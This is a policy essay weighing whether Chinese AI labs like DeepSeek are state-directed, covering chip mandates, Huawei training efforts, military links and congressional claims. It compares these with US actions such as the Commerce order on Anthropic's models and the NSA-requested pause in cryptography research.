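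ChinaTalk described three ways officials might handle a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Officials could let the lab release it with little interference, give it first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it secret inside labs and government. The last two would give the state great power over who used the model, but they wouldn't show that the state had asked the lab to build it.

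### DeepSeek's failed run on Huawei chips

The best evidence of officials trying to influence a lab's core work comes from a Financial Times article, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025). It cites three people who said that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips and ran into persistent technical problems.

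Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run on Huawei's chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model to answer users). The training problems were the main reason it missed a planned launch in May.

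Olcott and Wu wrote that the authorities "encouraged" DeepSeek, and other outlets used stronger words when they retold the story. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* said the authorities "urged" it, and The Register's version, excerpted in Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, said DeepSeek "faced pressure". All of these accounts trace back to the same three people, and none adds evidence of an order.

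Officials certainly wanted to direct DeepSeek, since they were trying to choose which chips it used, but they don't seem to have succeeded. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia when Huawei's chips failed, nobody has reported a penalty, and a state-backed fund bought shares in the company the following year. DeepSeek more or less passed the test of whether a lab can refuse and carry on much as before.

But DeepSeek did spend months on the attempt while its rivals were releasing new models, so officials' wishes probably had some influence. It may also have had its own reasons to try. In April 2025 the American government restricted sales of the H20, the main chip Nvidia still sold in China, and did not ease the restriction until July, which would have given any Chinese lab a reason to want a second supplier.

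### Why is it so hard to train on unfamiliar chips?

A lab trains a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the calculation, and the chips exchange results before starting the next step. If one chip fails, the whole run may stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

Even quite reliable chips therefore cause trouble in large numbers. As an invented example, suppose a chip fails once every five years on average. In a cluster of 10,000, one will fail about every four and a half hours. If the lab loses half an hour to each failure, it loses about a tenth of its time. If the chips fail five times as often, there will be a failure about every 53 minutes, and the lab will lose more than a third of its time. A chip that works well when tested alone can thus be very hard to train on.

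Huawei's chips had unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and weaker software than Nvidia's, according to SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*, which summarises the Financial Times report. Slow connections leave chips idle while they wait for data. This affects DeepSeek's models more than most because they divide their work among many specialised sub-networks on different chips.

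The software problem takes longest to fix. A lab's engineers write small programs called kernels that make particular calculations run fast on a particular chip. DeepSeek had spent years tuning its kernels for Nvidia's chips and would have had to rewrite many of them. If a run on new chips goes wrong, the cause could be a faulty chip, a mistake in a kernel or a bad choice in the model's design, and engineers can lose weeks finding out which.

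Inference is less demanding than training. A fairly small group of chips can answer a user's question, and if a chip breaks, the company can send the question to another group. This is why DeepSeek could use Huawei's chips for inference while giving up on them for training.

### From questions about Nvidia orders to refusals

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials demanded that technology companies justify their orders for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy American export rules. According to SemiWiki's summary, the purpose was to help Huawei's sales. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that the government also reviewed the security of Nvidia's chips and urged AI companies to buy domestic chips during the review.

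Chinese chipmakers benefited from this. Cambricon, which competes with Huawei, made a profit of 1.03 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 after losing 533 million a year earlier. *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek* (Yeo and Li, 2025) links the surge in demand to Beijing's encouragement of homegrown technology.

The state went beyond encouragement that autumn. The Financial Times reported in September that the CAC had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips, and that some unfinished ones had to remove foreign chips.

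In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, and Chinese officials had to decide whether to allow it in. Customs officers at first held it up. In late January 2026, Reuters reported that the government had cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 in total and had given DeepSeek conditional approval. But in February Nvidia told investors that it hadn't yet earned anything from these sales and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

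On the three-level scale, the reported measures come out like this:

| Measure | What officials did | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips for R2 | Encouraged DeepSeek to use them | Attempted direction through guidance |
| H20 orders | Asked companies for reasons | Supervision, with a hint of approval power |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Told named companies to stop buying | Approval power, used to refuse |
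| State-funded data centres | Required domestic chips | Direction of the data centres, not of private labs |
| H200 | Cleared some buyers, with conditions | Approval power |

A veto limits a lab's choice of chips much more than its choice of research projects, because the lab has fewer chips to choose from. Suppose Lantern, the invented start-up, prefers Nvidia's newest chips, then the H200, then the H20, and Huawei's last. American rules remove the first choice. If Chinese officials refuse the next two, Lantern has to use chips from Huawei or another domestic maker, so the officials have in effect chosen its hardware without ordering it to use any.

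This is the closest the Chinese state has come to directing the labs' frontier work, but it has left them some alternatives. The January approvals show that large companies could get exceptions. Labs could also keep using the Nvidia chips they already had, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could still use Nvidia hardware.

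Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials had also considered a more intrusive condition, which would require companies to buy a certain proportion of domestic chips with every H200 order. The state would then plainly be using its approval of H200 orders to direct purchases of domestic chips. It isn't clear whether the final conditions included this requirement.

The five-year plan leaves open how far officials will go in requiring domestic products. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and other technologies, but Trivium China found no explicit demand for a sweeping switch to domestic products in that spring's planning documents. One reason for caution may be that officials know the labs still need foreign hardware. In June 2026, Yang Jianlei conceded in Hongqi Wengao, a Party magazine carried on Qiushi's website, that China had not fundamentally escaped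 its dependence on others for high-end training chips.

### Which chips do DeepSeek's newer models use?

DeepSeek seems to have relied on Nvidia chips for the hardest part of training its 2026 models. An American official told Reuters in February 2026 that the company had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced, which American rules barred from China. The official gave no public evidence. If the claim is true, DeepSeek ignored both governments' preferences when it chose chips to train the model.

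Huawei's chips have since taken on more of the work. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts an existing model and takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Feng cautioned that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but still struggling with training (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

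DeepSeek now reportedly plans to train its next big model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet, reported the plan on 3 November, citing several industry sources (relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). DeepSeek would use the newer Ascend 950 and train the model in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

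Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, see this mainly as a trade between the two companies, although at first sight it looks like officials getting what they asked for in 2025. Huawei has no frontier lab to prove that its chips can train the best models, and DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs. On 30 September DeepSeek published versions of several of its main software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips, the kind of rewriting it would have needed for R2. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mostly on Huawei's system by 2027 or 2028, and they also mention "external and internal pressure" to build a fully Chinese system.

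DeepSeek also appears to have some bargaining power. It is reportedly helping to shape the design of Huawei's future chips, in a closer relationship than suppliers and customers usually have (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*). A lab that was only following orders would be less likely to have a say in the chips' design.

American policy alone explains much of this. Washington put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025, so the company could not legally buy Nvidia's chips. A year later, Zhipu released an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. DeepSeek's case is harder to judge because American and Chinese officials were pushing it in the same direction. The V5 plan is best described as DeepSeek's own choice from options that both governments had limited.

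### Cheap power and public customers

The state also helps supply the labs with computing power. Under the five-year plan, the government will build up national computing centres and encourage public bodies to buy computing services or lease computing power. A separate plan for the energy sector, also translated by CSET, sets a 2027 target for laying the foundations of coordinated computing and electricity supply. Cities also offer support, such as the vouchers worth about 600 million yuan that Shanghai announced in 2025 to pay part of companies' bills for rented computing.

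Most of this support leaves labs free to build what they like, but some of it depends on which chips they use. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. Companies had complained that domestic chips cost more to run because they reportedly needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output.

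The discount more than covers the extra electricity. A data centre whose chips use 40 percent more electricity at half the price pays 30 percent less for power than one with H20s at the full rate. A company could still decline the offer and pay more, so the subsidy on its own is encouragement. But the choice is less free when the CAC is also telling the same companies not to buy certain Nvidia chips.

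Data could become another form of state support. Trivium China notes that the state holds an enormous amount of data that private companies can't easily get, and that the five-year plan provides for high-quality datasets in fields such as energy, health care and finance. A lab that wanted this data might have to accept conditions. It would then have a reason to train models for those fields, but the plan doesn't require it to request the data.

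The state has less power over DeepSeek as a customer than its heavy use of the company's models suggests. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" built on DeepSeek's models to help with paperwork, and many other local governments installed the models around the same time. They didn't have to pay DeepSeek, because the weights are free to download. A lab that depended on government contracts would have to care much more about what officials wanted next. Zhipu has sold more to businesses and public bodies than DeepSeek has, so it is probably more exposed to this pressure.

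### Does DeepSeek work for the military?

A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and bodies connected to the defence industry, and had provided services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the procurement data.

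There is better evidence that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek's models. Reuters later found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. This interest is consistent with the new five-year plan, which, according to Janes, prioritises what Chinese planners call "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and autonomous systems.

But a tender shows what the buyer wants, and any arms company can download DeepSeek's weights and build on them without telling DeepSeek, so even 150 mentions are weak evidence that the lab itself is involved. The claim about services to research institutions would be much stronger evidence, because DeepSeek would have had to provide those services itself. However, the official did not publish a contract or name a project.

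*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that China's advanced AI systems are a serious and growing threat to American national security. That may be true whether or not the labs cooperate with the army, because an open model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to military hackers in any country, even if they have no contact with its makers.

A contract would not prove that the state directs DeepSeek, either. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had contracts with the American military, and few people would conclude that the Pentagon chose their research. DeepSeek would find it harder to refuse, though. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a founder who turned down such a request would be taking a serious risk. If officials ordered DeepSeek to build or adapt a model for the PLA, they would be directing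 it. But the American official accused DeepSeek of helping willingly and did not describe such an order.

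## What are the cases for and against calling the labs state-directed?

People who call China's labs state-directed mostly argue from what the Party could make them do, while those who disagree mostly argue from what the labs have done so far. The first argument can go wrong because officials may not use a power they have, and the second because they may give orders that never become public. The United States is a useful comparison because in 2026 its government also restricted a lab's models and reportedly asked several labs to stop a line of research.

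### OpenAI's description of DeepSeek

In its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI policy, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" (Lehane, 2025).

Lehane claims that the Party could compel DeepSeek to alter its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law could force the company to hand over its users' data. Both claims are reasonable, because a company whose staff, products and funding all depend on official goodwill would find it very hard to refuse a demand from the security services.

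Lehane also writes that the state already controls DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek uses people's data to train systems "for the CCP's use". But he doesn't cite an order, a contract or a state shareholder. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time. It may have received tax breaks or local grants, as many Chinese technology companies do, but he gives no amount.

A lab that "could be compelled" is not necessarily "state-controlled", though it is easy to infer one from the other because the second phrase appears one sentence after the first. A court, for example, can compel a bank to hand over a customer's records without running the bank.

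OpenAI also stood to gain from the argument. In the same document, it proposed that data centres in allied countries should not use Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of internet policy researchers, called this an "increasingly tiresome trope" that Americans had already used against Huawei and TikTok. It said OpenAI was asking for a ban on a competitor, which is a little stronger than what Lehane wrote. OpenAI's self-interest is a reason to want evidence for its claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

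### What two congressional reports add

In its April investigation of DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) found that the lab sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington has designated as a Chinese military company. It also found that DeepSeek adjusts its answers to suit Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The committee thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied American models through distillation. It also said that DeepSeek appeared to use Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands of a kind that Washington restricts.

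All four findings could be true even if the state had no say in DeepSeek's research plan. The finding on propaganda comes closest to showing state direction, but it describes content rules that apply to every public chatbot in China. The findings on copying and chips are slight evidence against state direction, since Beijing wants China to rely less on American technology. The committee says DeepSeek's development is based on common Party tactics, but its summary doesn't show that anyone in the Party told DeepSeek to use them.

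In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the broader argument that releasing open-weight models is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. If the state had chosen this strategy for the labs, it would be directing them on something they care about a great deal.

The state's "AI+" policy supports open-source development, and state-linked investors own part of DeepSeek. But DeepSeek was already publishing its weights in 2024, before any of them invested. In the summer of 2026, officials discussed limiting the release of open models, which is hard to reconcile with open release being the state's own strategy, though they may have wanted labs to spread ordinary models and hold back the best ones. A simpler explanation is that the state supports a practice the labs began for their own reasons,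 such as attracting developers who had never heard of them.

The House report also has public annexes on state support and on Zhipu's relationship with the Chinese army's cyber force, and a classified annex. The classified material could be much stronger than the rest of the report, but outsiders can't give it any weight without seeing it.

### Does the Party need to own a company to control it?

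Political scientists who study "party-state capitalism" offer a better argument for direction. In *Party-state capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that the Party now puts its political survival ahead of economic development. Besides owning companies and intervening in markets, it disciplines private capital and expects entrepreneurs to follow the Party line. Rithmire (2020) describes the functions and interests of state and private owners as blending.

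Democracies such as Norway, Brazil and India also have large state-owned companies, as Kardon and Rithmire (2025) note in *Party-State Capitalism*. They argue that China differs because the party-state's interventions go beyond ownership and serve a very broad idea of regime security. If they are right, it hardly matters how small the National AI Fund's stake in DeepSeek is.

Applied to the labs, the argument would go roughly like this:

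1. The Party can punish any founder, whoever owns the company.
2. Every founder knows this.
3. Founders therefore do what the Party wants without waiting for an order.
4. So the Party directs the labs.

The first two steps are hard to dispute after what happened to Jack Ma and the founders of Manus. The third depends on whether founders know what the Party wants. Everyone at Moonshot knows roughly what Kimi shouldn't say about Tiananmen, and Chinese labs seem to censor more than the published tests require. But a founder who wanted to please the Party would struggle to tell which model architecture it prefers, or how much to spend on coding agents. He would have little guidance except general plans about factories, and Liang Wenfeng has felt free to put those near the bottom of his list.

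Step 3 is therefore convincing for political content and security, where the Party's wishes are clear, but much less convincing for technical research. This could change quickly if the Party became more specific about research, because the fear of punishment is already there.

The scholars don't claim that officials choose companies' research projects, either. If the Party puts survival before development, officials have most reason to step in when a company looks like a threat, for example because it is leaking data or leaving the country. Most of the harshest known interventions fit that description. The same motive could lead the Party to stop a lab from building a model that trains itself, which would be a major intervention in research.

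### Bargaining, rivalry and incentives

Specialists on Chinese regulation usually describe a messier relationship. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes the approach as "managed pluralism", while other scholars have described it as state-controlled. Matt Sheehan, Angela Zhang and Barry Naughton each describe part of how this works, though none denies that the Party is powerful.

Companies help shape the rules they have to follow. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) describes how Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfakes". Regulators later used Tencent's term in their rules on synthetic media. DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard for testing chatbots. Both cases are good evidence that officials listen to companies, at least about the wording of rules. But Meta and Manus had no published draft to comment on before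 the order to undo their deal.

Government agencies also have different aims. A state fund bought more of DeepSeek soon after the CAC reportedly began investigating the company, which would be odd if a single office were running it. Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) explains why such differences protect companies only sometimes. In her account, Chinese agencies tend to be lenient until the top leaders signal displeasure, and then they all rush to act together. The crackdown that began in 2020 followed this pattern. A lab can benefit from rivalry between agencies as long as Xi Jinping has no strong view about the lab.

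Naughton's *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy* (2021) emphasises the state's use of investment funds, which also bring in private capital, to steer companies towards favoured industries. A company can turn down this funding if it has other sources of money, so the case against calling the labs state-directed is stronger for DeepSeek than for Zhipu.

Competition between the labs is another reason to doubt that they follow a common plan. Lin (2026) calls it brutal in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. A planner who could assign work would probably not have DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba all spend money on similar general-purpose models. Still, a government may want companies to compete, as China's did with electric cars, and competition between five labs doesn't rule out state pressure on one of them.

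Zhang's and Naughton's books came out before most of the 2025 and 2026 measures. They are a good guide to how the Chinese state has usually treated private companies, but they can't show whether it has begun to treat AI labs differently.

### What can silence prove?

No order telling a private lab what to research has become public. How strongly this counts against calling the labs state-directed depends on how likely it is that such an order would become public if it existed.

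Suppose each instruction has a one in ten chance of reaching a reporter. If officials have given only one instruction, there is a 90 percent chance that the public has heard nothing. If they have given 20, the chance that at least one has become public is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that officials don't regularly give orders about research, but very poor evidence that they haven't given one or two.

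The real chance that at least one of 20 instructions leaks would be lower than 88 percent, because a lab that is good at keeping one secret is probably good at keeping others.

The one-in-ten figure may also be wrong. Reporters have learned of a lot of guidance on other subjects, such as travel, American investors, Huawei chips and the export talks, sometimes within weeks. But those measures affected many people, including investors, engineers and executives' families. A suggestion about research might involve only an official and Liang Wenfeng. Liang would eventually have to tell his researchers to work on something else, but he could do so without explaining why.

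Self-restraint is even harder to detect, because it leaves no instruction for anyone to leak.

Governments can keep this kind of secret even where the press is free. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that American officials and AI companies had been talking privately about code-breaking since the summer of 2026, and that the talks stayed secret for months. So Washington was apparently not leaving the labs' research alone that autumn, even though it had published no orders.

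### The American order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, the latter built for the general public. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

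On the scale used for China, this was approval power. It was also broader than China's draft export list in one respect, because it covered the use of a model over the internet and the Chinese draft does not. The Commerce Department treated such use as an export, although its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. The Chinese ministry published its draft and asked for comments, while the American letter took effect on the day it arrived.

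Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process that was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

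On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the limits on Mythos. It ended the whole directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert. But a week later, The Straits Times reported that only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos.

### The pause in cryptography research

In the second American case, the government's influence reached further into research. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google's work had practically stopped in November, and one of the two people said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The requests became public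 in early December.

Other accounts are less definite. VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had paused. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had consulted the government closely about what to reveal and when, and had restricted access to their findings (Anthropic, 2026). But they didn't announce a pause, and they cited a leading cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

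If Reuters' sources are right, the NSA used guidance to veto a line of research at three private labs. This falls short of full direction because the agency stopped a project without assigning one. Even so, nobody has documented Chinese officials stopping a private lab's research in this way. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at any important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

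VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The effect is similar to that of the CAC's power over launches, but the US has no published test or list of approved models.

The two countries compare as follows:

| Domain | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People | Some researchers, and some of their relatives, reportedly need permission to travel | The June order kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from two models for two to three weeks |
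| Money | Some labs reportedly need approval to take American capital | A government committee can block foreign investments on security grounds |
| Public products | A lab must pass the CAC's filing before launch | Officials have reportedly held back some unreleased models |
| Transfers abroad | Draft rules require some licences but exempt online access | The June order covered online access for 18 days |
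| Research and computing | Officials have pressed labs over chips, with no known order on research goals | Labs reportedly paused cryptography research at the NSA's request |

If DeepSeek counts as state-controlled merely because the state could compel it, or because officials have interfered with its work, then Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would count as state-controlled too.

Rivalry may explain why the two governments have come to resemble each other. *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) describes a spiral in which states draw their own companies into security work because their rivals are doing the same. Each government then tries to depend less on the other. China's talks about restricting its best models took place within weeks of the American order on Mythos, a model that worried Chinese officials. The timing fits the theory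 but doesn't prove that one measure led to the other.

### Which differences survive?

The clearest remaining difference is that an American lab can take its government to court. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over concerns that the military could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 President Trump and his defence secretary responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was illegal and "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

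Anthropic lost a separate case a month later, when an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could apply the label under a different rule and keep Claude out of Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Refusing the American government can therefore be expensive, and the courts don't always help. But Anthropic got a hearing both times and won once. In China, nobody can appeal a security review like the one that undid the Manus sale, and no frontier lab is known to have sued the state over any of the measures taken since 2025.

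American labs can also disagree in public. Anthropic criticised the June order within hours, while no Chinese lab is known to have said anything similar about a Chinese measure. The difference is smaller when the subject is secret. The American labs kept quiet about the NSA's requests for months, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research. Altman may well believe that, and Liang might sincerely agree with a Chinese restriction, but outsiders would learn less from Liang's saying so because he could face much worse consequences for disagreeing.

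Freedom to travel is another large difference. No one has reported that an American agency requires AI researchers at private labs to ask permission for a family holiday. Security clearances could narrow the difference a little, since holders generally have to report foreign trips in advance. A researcher who disliked that could switch to a subject that needs no clearance, or leave the country.

American chatbots also don't have to pass a government test on what they say about the president before the public can use them.

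These differences affect how easily a lab can refuse a government request. If Chinese officials asked DeepSeek to drop a line of research, the request would be closer to direction than the NSA's request to Anthropic, because DeepSeek would have less chance of refusing and carrying on much as before. The differences don't show how often Chinese officials make such requests.
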